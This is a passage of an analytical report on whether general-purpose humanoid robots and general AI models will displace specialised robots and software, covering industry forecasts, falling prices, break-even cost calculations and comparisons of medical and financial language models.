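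Adam Jonas, one of the Morgan Stanley analysts, warns of "a lot of false precision" in such scenarios, and he seems to be right. The bank's forecast of 302.3 million humanoids in China has four significant figures because the bank calculated it by multiplying several guesses together.

Bank of America bases its case on a shortage of workers, which is easier to predict because everyone who will be 40 or older in 2060 has already been born. Roland Berger expects China's working-age population to fall by 24% between 2025 and 2050 and Europe's by 18%. Shortages would make companies willing to pay more for humanoids that work, but also for specialised machines, immigrant workers or better software, so they don't by themselves imply three billion humanoids.

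### Government plans

China has the most ambitious government programme. In 2023, its industry ministry issued guidance calling for mass production of humanoids by 2025, and for a secure supply chain and wide use in the real economy by 2027. Chinese companies made about 15,000 of the roughly 16,000 humanoids produced worldwide in 2025, according to Roland Berger. That probably counts as mass production, although it's small compared with the 295,000 industrial robots China installs each year. The 2027 goal looks harder to meet. Roland Berger says no mature end-to-end supply chain exists yet, and that many suppliers of smaller parts are still testing and need at least one or two more years to reach mass production.

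Sparenblek and colleagues report that China's five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, makes embodied intelligence, AI that controls physical machines, one of the country's core industries of the future. That status gives companies access to state funds and faster regulation. Officials also face political pressure because their performance reviews depend partly on innovation. The state has supplied about half of the money Chinese investors have put into robotics since 2025.

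Sparenblek and colleagues note that China has often beaten its targets for products that need scale and subsidies, such as electric cars, but has struggled with technologies such as advanced chips. Humanoids need both large-scale production and technical advances. The government can pay factories to build more robots, but that doesn't guarantee the robots will be able to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

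South Korea's government is aiming for far fewer humanoids, 1,000 a year by 2029, while Goldman Sachs thinks Korean supply chains could support 74,000 in 2030. Goldman also counts Korean parts in robots, which explains some of the gap, but the government appears to be planning for a much slower start.

In *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, a study commissioned by Finland's parliament, Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025) expect humanoids' effects on society to appear in five to 20 years, between about 2030 and 2045. They say the technology needs this long to mature and spread, and warn that companies' reluctance, regulation and people's discomfort with human-like machines could slow it down.

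The Finnish researchers used a language model to generate possible effects of widespread humanoids in 20 areas of life, from logistics to health care, and people then judged which ones mattered. This is a good way to produce a long list of issues for a parliament to consider, but it adds little evidence about dates because the method assumes that humanoids will become widespread.

### How cheap humanoids have become

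In 2023 the Chinese company Unitree charged about $82,600 (593,400 yuan) for its average humanoid, according to Hindustan Times. By 2025 the average was about $23,000 (166,400 yuan), a drop of 72%. Some of this drop may reflect customers choosing smaller models, such as the G1, which sells for $13,500. But prices for comparable machines have fallen too. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, has a humanoid that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and a Chinese equivalent now costs about $50,000.

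Other industries paid for much of this progress. Consumer drone makers created a market for small, powerful motors, and electric car makers improved batteries. Robot makers can also buy more parts from ordinary suppliers instead of ordering laboratory-grade ones. Du and Isayama estimate that this, together with simpler designs and manufacturing, cut the cost of making a humanoid by about 40% in one year, to between $30,000 and $150,000 in 2023.

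Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. Western companies still spend $90,000 to $100,000 to produce each pilot model. Morgan Stanley expects prices to fall much more slowly, from $200,000 in rich countries in 2024 to $150,000 in 2028 and $50,000 in 2050. Chinese companies already sell humanoids for less than $50,000, so either the bank has underestimated how fast prices will fall or it has a much more capable machine in mind.

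The second explanation matters because a cheap body doesn't make a humanoid's work cheap. The Norwegian company 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, about $6,000 a year, which would be a bargain if it could replace a full-time cleaner. But Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to bring a humanoid to customers' homes to clean. A rival, Asimov, charges $10 an hour, after a free first visit, for a human cleaner covered in sensors. Its price is low because it wants the data.

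Roland Berger projects that an advanced humanoid will eventually cost about $2 an hour to operate. A $25,000 robot would have to work 12,500 hours, or about six years of single shifts, for the purchase price alone to average $2 an hour. The hourly cost is higher if the robot wears out sooner or spends half its time waiting for help. Falling prices are good evidence that manufacturers will be able to make humanoids cheaply, but price is not the main obstacle to their use, because robots priced at $13,500 are still not common in factories.

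### How a vision-language-action model controls a robot

Engineers used to program a robot's movements one by one or steer the robot by remote control. With a vision-language-action model, they can give the robot an instruction instead. The model produces one token after another, as a chatbot does, but some of its tokens stand for movements.

To represent movements this way, an engineer might divide the distance a hand can travel in one step into 256 levels and give each level its own token. Other tokens can represent turning the wrist or closing the gripper. The model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", then produces a short string of movement tokens. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats until the cup is on the shelf.

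Du and Isayama describe an early example, Google's RT-2, from July 2023. Google started with models trained on large amounts of text and images, then trained them further on a database of robot movements that had taken a year and a half to collect. The first stage teaches the model what a cup or a shelf is, and the second teaches it how to move. The hope is that a robot can then handle an object that never appeared in the movement data, because the model already recognises it from pictures.

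A large model is usually too slow to control every motor directly. Roland Berger says humanoids need control loops of five to ten milliseconds, which means correcting their movements 100 to 200 times a second. Most developers therefore split the software in two. A larger model interprets the scene and plans what to do, while a faster controller turns the plan into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced.

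General AI models may be able to do some of this without special training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wasn't designed for robots, but when researchers connected it to a robotic arm and a camera, it taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. This is some evidence against Yann LeCun's view that language models can't deal with the physical world. The evidence would be much stronger if the model had tidied a house it had never seen, since a few bad brushstrokes don't ruin a painting or hurt anyone.

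Supporters also expect robots to improve because they will collect their own training data. Agibot, a company in Shanghai, hopes to use recordings from the robots it sells to improve its software, and then sell more robots as a result. One Californian robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots would collect training data much faster than YouTube gains video. How useful that data would be depends on the robots' jobs, and robots that mostly perform on stage will collect little data about other work.

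### Whether advanced AI would bring robots sooner

The bank and consultancy forecasts mostly assume steady progress in AI rather than human-level AI in the early 2030s. If software is holding robots back, human-level AI could make them advance much faster than forecast. Roland Berger estimates that software and the surrounding industry are three to five years behind the hardware, and that robots need another five to ten years to work in open-ended environments. A human-level AI researcher might shorten both periods by designing better control models, running simulations and finding cheaper ways to make parts.

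Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson use the term "industrial explosion" for what could follow, in which robots build factories that build more robots. A rough calculation shows why this could be fast. A $25,000 robot whose work is worth $10,000 a year, the figure Jonas uses for an average worker worldwide, earns the price of a second robot in two and a half years. If its work is worth $50,000 a year, it takes six months. Doubling the number of robots would take longer if the calculation included running costs, if some of the earnings weren't reinvested, or if a growing supply of robots reduced the value of their work.

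Gajewski's self-assembling robot would be a smaller step towards this than it sounds. In Roland Berger's forecast for 2035, assembly and the supply chain, including overheads, energy and labour, make up only 15% of the industry's revenue, so even free assembly by robots would cut the price by 15% at most. To reproduce without human labour, robots would also have to mine the raw materials and make the motors, chips and batteries, as well as the machines that produce those parts.

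Some parts need equipment that factories can't quickly get more of. Tesla uses planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Du and Isayama report that each screw takes an hour or more to make and needs high-precision grinding machines, which are in limited supply and come mostly from Japan and Europe. If each robot used ten screws and each screw took an hour of machine time, making a million robots a year would take ten million machine-hours, or about 1,700 machines running 6,000 hours a year. Getting that many machines is a serious problem for a company that wants a million robots next year, but not a reason to expect a delay of decades. AI might also find a design that doesn't use the screws.

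Even very capable AI can't eliminate all the waiting in physical testing. The robotics company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, which takes 231 days to test at one bend per second. Engineers can bend the wires faster and test many designs at once, but very fast bending may not resemble normal wear. Simulations help only if someone has already measured how the material fails.

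Other delays depend on suppliers, builders and regulators. Roland Berger expects many suppliers to need one or two years to reach mass production, and new safety standards to take at least two or three years. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory adds another six months to two years or more. Done one after another, these steps would add about three and a half to seven years. Much of this work could overlap, and a government in a hurry could shorten some of it.

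Human-level software would therefore probably make capable humanoids available years earlier than the banks forecast, but large numbers would still arrive some years after the software. The delay could be longer outside China, where trade rules may prevent robot makers from buying 13 critical components from Chinese suppliers. Roland Berger says such restrictions make critical components two to three times as expensive.

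## The case that specialised robots will do most of the work

Companies already buy robots in large numbers, and very few are humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots working worldwide in 2025, more than double the total seven years earlier. Of the new robots, 59% handle goods or load and unload other machines, and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. The table adds service-robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

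| Type of robot | Sold or installed in 2025 | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 34.2 million | Household chores |
| Industrial | Just over 600,000 | Handling, machine tending, welding |
| Professional service | Almost 250,000 | Moving goods, guiding visitors, cleaning floors |
| Surgical | 8,400 | Operations |
| Full-size humanoid, for commercial use | About 7,000 | Specialised tasks, often under remote control |

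The service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher. The federation's humanoid figure leaves out robots under 140 centimetres, such as Unitree's popular G1, and robots for research or entertainment. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) counts humanoids of every kind and finds that companies shipped more than 18,000 in 2025. More than 85% went into performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

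Companies shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60%, service and guidance about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehouses and logistics 5%. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, instead estimates that over 70% of 19,100 humanoids went to industrial and commercial users, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently, since a dancing robot that a shopping centre rents could count as either entertainment or commercial.

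Either way, humanoids are a small share of working robots. Counterpoint's percentages imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months. At the rate the federation forecasts for 2026, factories would have installed about 80 industrial robots for each of those humanoids. Even if all the industrial and commercial humanoids in Smart Analytics Global's figures went to factories, the ratio would be about 24 to one.

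However, it may be misleading to count every industrial robot as a specialist. The International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* explains that the federation uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable "multipurpose manipulator". An arm counts as specialised only because engineers have to set it up for each job. If software made this setup unnecessary, the same arm would become a fairly general robot without changing shape.

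Amazon's warehouses are the usual example of what specialised robots can do. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, which made low wheeled robots that carry shelves to workers. This removes the walk to the shelf, which a humanoid would still have to make. Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Amazon's warehouse robots will save it $10 billion a year by 2030, and treats Amazon's continued investment in such machines as evidence against humanoids. But Amazon chose these robots when nobody could sell it a useful humanoid. Its choice shows that specialised robots can beat human workers at some jobs, and is weaker evidence of how they would compare with a good humanoid.

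### The debate at IROS

At the IROS debate in 2026, Mason argued for specialist robots alongside Nancy Amato, Toshi Fukuda and Yu Sun. Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu argued for generalists. Mason compared robots to animals, which have evolved to suit different niches, and said nobody thinks every animal should be a human. He concluded that some robots should be generalists and others specialists, in a mix that depends on the application. He thinks specialists would stay useful even if engineers built a humanoid equal to a person.

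Mason also says that early fiction made all robots humanoids, much as early astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe. From the 1960s, engineers learned that robots could have other shapes, and he sees a return to building only humanoids as vanity. The comparison is a good warning against assuming that a robot must look like a person, but a buyer may have a practical reason to want a human shape.

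The animal comparison is weaker than it looks, because every new kind of robot needs a design team, a factory and a repair service, and a new species doesn't. A better comparison is with people, who are generalists. Households and companies have plenty of human labour available but still buy dishwashers and packing machines, because those machines do some jobs better or more cheaply. That would still be a reason to buy them if human-equivalent robots existed, though a weaker one if the robots' labour were much cheaper than a person's.

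Mason's account covers only his own side of the debate. Brett Adcock, chief executive of the humanoid maker Figure, argues for general-purpose robots. Gulf Today quotes him as saying that the choice is between millions of types of robot, each with its own task, and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says supporters also hope that a humanoid could be a "drop-in replacement" for a person in places built for people.

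Biswas himself says humanoids are rarely the right solution today. To move a block, a wheeled robot mostly has to plan positions because its base is stable, but a walking robot also has to plan forces, velocities and accelerations, or it may fall over. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* finds that other robots can do many of the jobs proposed for humanoids, including repetitive assembly, more effectively, and that copying the full range of human movement adds cost without guaranteeing better results.

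Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggests that many different robots working together could match the range of tasks a human can do. This would be an alternative to Adcock's choice between millions of machines and one, since a few dozen types might cover most of what a hospital or farm needs. But somebody would still have to make the robots cooperate, and any task that none of them could do would need a person or another machine.

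Several people on each side sell the kind of robot they recommend. Romain Moulin runs Exotec, which makes purpose-built warehouse robots. Rodney Brooks and Benjie Holson, who criticise humanoids in the Gulf Today article, work at Robust AI, which makes robots for factories and warehouses. Brooks also co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum. Adcock needs investors and customers to believe in humanoids. Biswas's opinion deserves more weight than most because he works on humanoids and would gain from enthusiasm about them.

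### When a specialised machine is cheaper

A specialised machine usually costs a lot to design and install but little to run for each item it handles. A general-purpose robot should cost less to set up for a new job, but more per item because it works more slowly. Let F be the set-up cost and c the cost per item, with s for the specialist and g for the generalist. Handling n items costs Fs + cs × n with the specialist and Fg + cg × n with the generalist. The two costs are equal when

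n = (Fs − Fg) / (cg − cs)

Suppose, for illustration, that a specialised packing machine costs $500,000 to set up and 2 cents per item to run, while general-purpose robots cost $50,000 to set up and 10 cents per item. The machine saves 8 cents per item, so it recovers its extra $450,000 setup cost after about 5.6 million items. Packing a million items would cost $150,000 with the robots and $520,000 with the machine. Packing 20 million would cost just over $2 million with the robots and $900,000 with the machine.

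Changes to the product favour general-purpose robots over specialised machines. For example, a specialised machine might be $350,000 cheaper for packing 10 million items if the product never changes. But if the company redesigns the product twice, and each redesign costs $200,000 in new parts for the specialised machine and $10,000 to retrain the general-purpose robots, the robots become $30,000 cheaper for the same number of items. If the product fails, the company can also move the robots to another job, whereas it may have to scrap a machine that fits only one shape of box.

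The table shows how the break-even point moves when one or two of the original costs change.

| Change | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 million items |
| Generalist costs nothing to set up | 6.3 million |
| Generalist costs 5 cents per item | 15 million |
| Generalist costs 3 cents per item | 45 million |
| Specialist costs $250,000 to set up | 2.5 million |
| Specialist costs $250,000 to set up and generalist costs 5 cents per item | 6.7 million |

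In this example, the generalist's cost per item matters far more than its set-up cost, which is already low. Cost per item is the robot's hourly cost divided by the number of items it handles in an hour, so a robot that costs $10 an hour and handles 100 items an hour costs 10 cents per item. At the $2 an hour that Roland Berger projects for an advanced humanoid, this would fall to 2 cents, and the specialist would never recover its extra set-up cost. If the humanoid handled only 50 items an hour, it would cost 4 cents per item, and the specialist would be cheaper overall above 22.5 million items.

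The last two rows show that specialised robots can get cheaper too. The International Federation of Robotics says easier programming and system integration are already reducing the cost of deploying industrial robots. Better AI might therefore help both kinds of robot and leave the break-even point roughly unchanged. The calculation leaves out the cost of safety equipment and breakdowns, which could favour either kind.

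Moulin gives the example of a dishwasher, which costs about $1,000 and washes dishes faster than a humanoid would. He compares it with humanoids priced at $50,000 to $250,000, although Unitree's average price in 2025 was about $23,000. He also counts the humanoid's entire price against one chore, when a family would presumably want it to load the dishwasher, fold clothes and tidy up as well. Moulin accepts that humanoids may make sense in homes and other places where tasks vary a lot. He is confident mostly about warehouses, where the work is predictable and the volumes are huge.

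### Mass production of a single design

The break-even formula treats each robot's price as fixed, but a general-purpose robot could become much cheaper if companies made millions of identical copies. If a humanoid costs $1 billion to develop, the development cost per robot is $10,000 when the company sells 100,000 and $100 when it sells 10 million. A specialised machine that costs $5 million to develop for a market of 500 buyers also has a development cost of $10,000 per machine, but its maker can't lower that by selling millions more because no one else needs the machine.

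Making more of a robot part can lower its price. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a 2026 conference on robot learning, notes that some right hands cost less than left hands because manufacturers make more of them. The two are mirror images, so volume is probably the main reason for the difference.

Humanoid makers are far from a standard design. Fortune (2026) reports that China had more than 140 manufacturers and more than 330 models in 2025. Chinese companies made about 15,000 humanoids that year, an average of about 45 per model. Production was more concentrated than this average suggests, because AgiBot and Unitree accounted for 58% of installations worldwide, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). Still, mass production needs customers, who are waiting for robots that are cheap and useful. State-owned companies placed many of China's orders in 2025. Those orders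 may keep factories busy while the technology improves, but they don't show that private employers want the robots.

Using a single design for many jobs also requires compromises. A bigger battery makes a robot heavier, so it uses more energy. A dexterous hand adds needless cost when simple pincers can do the job, and a robot strong enough for heavy labour is more dangerous to people nearby, as Hindustan Times points out. ChinaTalk found that one leading company's best hands sell for $50,000 each, more than many complete humanoids.

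Manufacturers are responding by making different robots for different customers. AgiBot sells three product lines, and Galbot has launched a wheeled robot with two arms for heavy loads. IDC expects wheeled humanoids to be among the fastest-growing types, with shipments rising by about 120% a year until 2030. These robots could all run similar software but have bodies that suit some jobs much better than others. Sharing software would preserve some of the benefit of scale, but the result would be quite different from Adcock's one humanoid for everything.

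Specialised robots can also benefit from mass production, as robot vacuums already do. Their makers can buy the motors, batteries and cameras that other industries produce in bulk. Hauert expects technology from humanoids to help other kinds of robot, so investment in humanoids may lower the cost of the specialised robots that compete with them.

The generalists' better argument is that specialised robots still leave much of the work to people. In 2024, Western Europe had 267 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, North America had 204 and Asia had 131, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Even Western Europe had only one robot for about 37 workers, although factories are the easiest places to automate and engineers have been putting robots in them since the 1960s. Much of what people still do there probably involves small batches, frequent changes or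 awkward materials, since companies had good reason to automate the long, repetitive runs first.

These ratios understate how much work machines do. One welding robot may do the work of several welders, who no longer appear in the employment figures, and the ratios leave out presses, conveyors and other machines that aren't robots. But the ratios also show how many jobs remain for a robot that could learn each one cheaply. Most occupations outside factories have even fewer robots per worker.

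A specialised robot can be worthwhile even when each site has little work for it. A family has only a few rooms to vacuum, but millions of families have similar floors, so a company can spread the cost of designing a robot vacuum across all of them. Specialised robots are less suited to work that differs from one customer to the next. Clearing up after a toddler is a common job, but the mess is different every day and in every home.

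### Before and after general-purpose robots work

People who predict that specialised robots will dominate may mean that these robots will do most of the work until general-purpose robots are good enough to compete, or that specialised robots will keep doing most of it afterwards. Moulin's forecast covers "the next decade", and most of his evidence concerns humanoids that are still expensive and slow.

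Specialised robots will almost certainly do most of the robotic work until general-purpose robots can do the same jobs, so the main question is how long that will take. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says solving the remaining problems will take many years and perhaps decades. Bank of America forecasts fast growth in shipments, but even its forecast implies a total of only about 2.4 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030, about half the number of industrial robots already at work. Specialised robots therefore seem very likely to outnumber humanoids and work more total hours until at least 2030.

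The claim that specialised robots will keep their lead afterwards needs a different argument, which Moulin offers. Suppose Tesla builds a humanoid that is as fast and agile as a person and costs less. To work faster, a warehouse would still have to redesign the work around machines that don't move like people. Fast conveyors and wheeled robots would keep their advantage wherever the volume was large enough to pay for them.

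The same logic can apply at home. Suppose a humanoid costs $2 an hour and takes an hour a day to wash a family's dishes by hand. That comes to $730 a year. A $1,000 dishwasher that lasts ten years costs $100 a year. If the humanoid takes ten minutes a day to load and empty it, that adds about $120. Leaving aside water and electricity, the dishwasher would save the family roughly $500 a year.

In that house, the dishwasher would wash nearly every plate, while the humanoid would probably work more hours and do many more kinds of job. Mason has good reason to say that specialists will stay useful, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they will do most of the work. After capable generalists arrive, specialists could still handle most of the items in factories and warehouses, while generalists did most of the robot hours in homes, hospitals and small workshops.

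How far general-purpose robots spread would also depend on how the cost of designing specialised machines changes. If an AI could design, test and program a custom machine for a few thousand dollars, specialised machines would be worthwhile for much smaller markets. A bakery with an odd-shaped loaf, for example, might get its own packing machine. General-purpose robots, such as humanoids, could assemble and install these machines.

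## Whether general-purpose software displaces specialised software

No good general-purpose robot exists yet, so nobody can observe how one would compete with specialised robots. Software is a better test of the claim that specialised systems will do most of the work for decades, because general-purpose AI is already in mass use. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If the claim is right about software, specialised programs should be competing successfully with such systems now.

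### Many services or one general system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that AI systems could together become able to do everything, without any single system being able to. One service might drive cars, another design spacecraft and another prove theorems. A further service would develop new ones for jobs that no existing system could do. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, and says that "comprehensive" means much the same as "general" in AGI, except that it describes the whole collection.

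His main reason is that people pay for services, and no service needs every ability. Driving software doesn't need to prove theorems, and engineers who want it to drive as well as possible will remove anything that uses computing power without improving the driving. Separate components are also easier to test and reuse, and one system can check another's work. Driving software can still be trained on records from many cars, and sharing the training splits its cost.

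Critics objected that building so many different systems would be expensive. Drexler answered that AI would do more and more of the development work. But he was writing almost four years before ChatGPT, when translation, summarising and programming usually needed separate systems. A large language model can do all three after being trained once, so a company that already uses it for two jobs can try it on a third at almost no extra cost. This weakens Drexler's argument that combining many abilities in one system brings little benefit.

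Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which people often cite in favour of general systems, describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes the program. In chess, the winning method was searching through enormous numbers of moves. In Go, it was search combined with learning from games the program played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

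Sutton's lesson is about methods, though, and a general method can produce a narrow product. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on search, which works for many problems, but it ran on special hardware and could only play chess. Sutton and Drexler could therefore both be right, because engineers could use the same learning methods everywhere and still build thousands of separate systems.

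Sutton's pattern threatens specialised products less directly. If developers train one model on more data of every kind, it may learn whatever a specialised model has learned. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale has kept winning but asks for what range of problems this will continue. Specialised models will probably lose their advantage soonest where their knowledge has been published.

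### Finance and medical models against general ones

Bloomberg built one of the first large language models for a single industry. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes the model, which has about 50 billion weights. Bloomberg tested it on five public sets of financial tasks and 12 of its own, and it did much better than the existing models it was compared with. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) still cites it as proof that specialised models are more effective in finance.

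Bloomberg's comparison is poor evidence for that claim today. One of the general models in it, GPT-NeoX, took only a third as much computing power to train as Bloomberg's model. Bloomberg's team couldn't run GPT-3 and relied on others' published results. GPT-4 came out in the same month as the paper, too late to be included. By May 2023, studies had found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 beat fine-tuned models (existing models trained further on specialised data) on some tasks and failed on others, according to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023).

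Microsoft's Medprompt study tested whether a general model needs medical training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises the method, which changes only how questions are put to the model. For each exam question, the software finds similar questions with worked answers and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes out its reasoning step by step. The software repeats the question with the multiple-choice options in a different order each time and combines the answers, so that a bias towards option B, for example, doesn't decide the result. With this method, a general model matched or beat specially trained medical models on standard tests. However, each question takes several runs, and diagnosing a real patient doesn't start from a list of options.

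More recent tests compare medical models with the general models they came from and with newer general models. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved the scores of two small models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, by about 17% and 20%. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical training, had the highest average score in the comparison. An even smaller Qwen3 model beat several larger medical models.

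*Medmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of medical tests. Further medical training improved results on most of the datasets. A newer general model scored slightly higher than one of the medical models on one group of tests (an average win rate of 0.559 against 0.552), but still scored well below it on open-ended questions (0.413 against 0.476).

These results fit the first part of Sutton's pattern, in which specialised knowledge helps for a while. A company can give the newest general model the same medical training and regain the lead, so the results don't show that specialising is a mistake. *Medmarks* expects such training to work for the best general models too. But the developers of most of those models keep the weights private, so a hospital can't retrain them freely. It can instead write better prompts, connect the model to its own documents, or settle for a weaker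 model that it can retrain.

Comparisons of finished models can't isolate the effect of specialised training. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

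### Two medical tests with opposite results

OpenEvidence is a language model for physicians that was trained on medical literature. Its developer says about 40% of physicians use it. In June 2026, two studies compared it with general models. One found that the general models were better, and the other found that OpenEvidence was better.

In the first study, published in Nature Medicine, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone tested OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, against models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

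Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the test answers in training. Oermann's team therefore added 100 real questions from physicians and had other physicians grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models did better again.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed physicians two anonymous answers to a question in their own specialty and asked which was better. Their main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence scored 24.7 for accuracy, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Its biggest lead was for the quality of its sources, where it scored 38.8.

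| | Oermann's study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Where physicians had asked them | A ChatGPT system for an organisation's staff | OpenEvidence |
| Physicians who judged the answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Score each answer separately | Choose the better of two answers |
| Better on real questions | General models | OpenEvidence |

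Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of product that performed better in that study. This could easily have affected the results, because physicians may ask specialised and general products different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for difficult cases.

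The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because Feng and colleagues also used questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still scored 14.1 for accuracy. Oermann's team used three AI models to grade the HealthBench answers, whereas Feng's team used physicians. When Feng and colleagues asked AI models to judge the same pairs of answers, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so this bias doesn't fully explain the disagreement either.

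GPT-5.5 may have done poorly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and every system scored above zero for accuracy when its answer was the longer one. A physician could get a longer answer by asking for more detail. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of the comparisons between the two, less accurate in about 15%, and equally accurate in the other 40%.

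Both studies have also raised questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians who took part. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed did so. The researchers don't work for the company, and they planned the analysis in advance. OpenEvidence accuses Oermann's team of hiding an interest in a competing product. Oermann says the team disclosed its relevant interests and stands by the results.

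Neither study measured whether patients did better, and general models have improved since June. Given both studies, it is hard to say that either kind of product is clearly ahead in medicine. The studies also provide little evidence about the older idea of narrow AI, because OpenEvidence is itself a language model. Feng and colleagues conclude that careful engineering for one group of users can improve answers, not that general models can't give good ones.

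### Work that needs different data, faster answers or official approval

Specialised models are less likely to be displaced where the important information isn't text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Books and websites describe what many proteins do but seldom give the position of every atom, so training a chatbot on more of them would not help it much with this task.

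AI weather models have a similar advantage. They learn from decades of temperature, pressure and wind data from around the globe, and predict the next values from the current ones. They support Sutton's view of methods, since much of their success comes from learning from large amounts of data, but they are as narrow as a chess computer. A general system such as a chatbot can make a weather model easier to use, by running it and explaining the forecast to a farmer, without replacing it.

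To detect fraud, a bank must check large numbers of card payments, each within a fraction of a second. The evidence is mostly numbers, such as the amount, the place and the time since the last purchase. A small model can do this quickly and cheaply. Recommendation software in an online shop has to be fast too, because it may need to rank thousands of products while a page loads. It also learns from the shop's own records of what customers clicked and bought, which no outside company's model has been trained on. A general model would be more useful for the few payments that need an investigation, or for customers who want to describe the kind of present they need.

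For medical devices, the main advantage of specialised software is legal. The US Food and Drug Administration authorises a device for a stated use, and the manufacturer has to provide evidence for that use. This is manageable for software that detects bleeding in brain scans. A general model has thousands of possible uses, and an update could change how it performs in any of them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* puts imaging and prediction tools for single tasks in a separate category from chatbots and assistants for physicians, because the evidence and risks are so different.

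Some of these advantages will last longer than others. Faster chips would reduce the speed problem, and developers can train general models on images or measurements as well as text. Private data and official approval are harder to overcome with computing power. But both can also favour a general model adapted to one job, and official approval doesn't require the model inside the product to be small or old.

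### The case for small models

A small model can do well on a single task even with very little other knowledge. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested models on sorting patients' online requests into categories. MacBERT, with 0.1 billion weights, beat a medical model and a general model 70 times its size. The comparison was unequal because the hospital had trained MacBERT on its own records, while the larger models had no examples. Still, the result shows why a model with extensive knowledge of pharmacology can do badly at this task, which mainly requires knowing which requests this hospital counts as repeat prescriptions.

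Small models also cost much less to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which presents Google's MedGemma, reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest MedGemma model and the most expensive model compared. Larger models often gave better answers, but MedGemma beat some much larger general-purpose models on medical images.

As with specialised robots, the savings from a specialised model have to cover its set-up cost. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per request, a small one costs a 500th of that, and preparing the small one costs $50,000. The small model would recover that cost after about five million requests. This would take almost 14 years for a hospital with 1,000 requests a day, but five days for a payment company with a million a day. If the price of the general model fell by 90%, the break-even point would rise to about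 51 million requests. The hospital therefore needs a reason other than cost to use the small model, such as greater accuracy or keeping patients' records on its own computers.

Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia argued in 2025 that small language models are good enough for much of what AI agents do. An agent's work includes many repetitive steps, such as pulling a date out of an email or putting an answer into a fixed format. A company could record how a large model handles those steps, train a small one on the records, and keep the large one for planning and unusual cases. The argument is sensible for steps that repeat often and are easy to check, but weaker for agents whose work changes from week to week, because someone would have to keep retraining and testing the small models.

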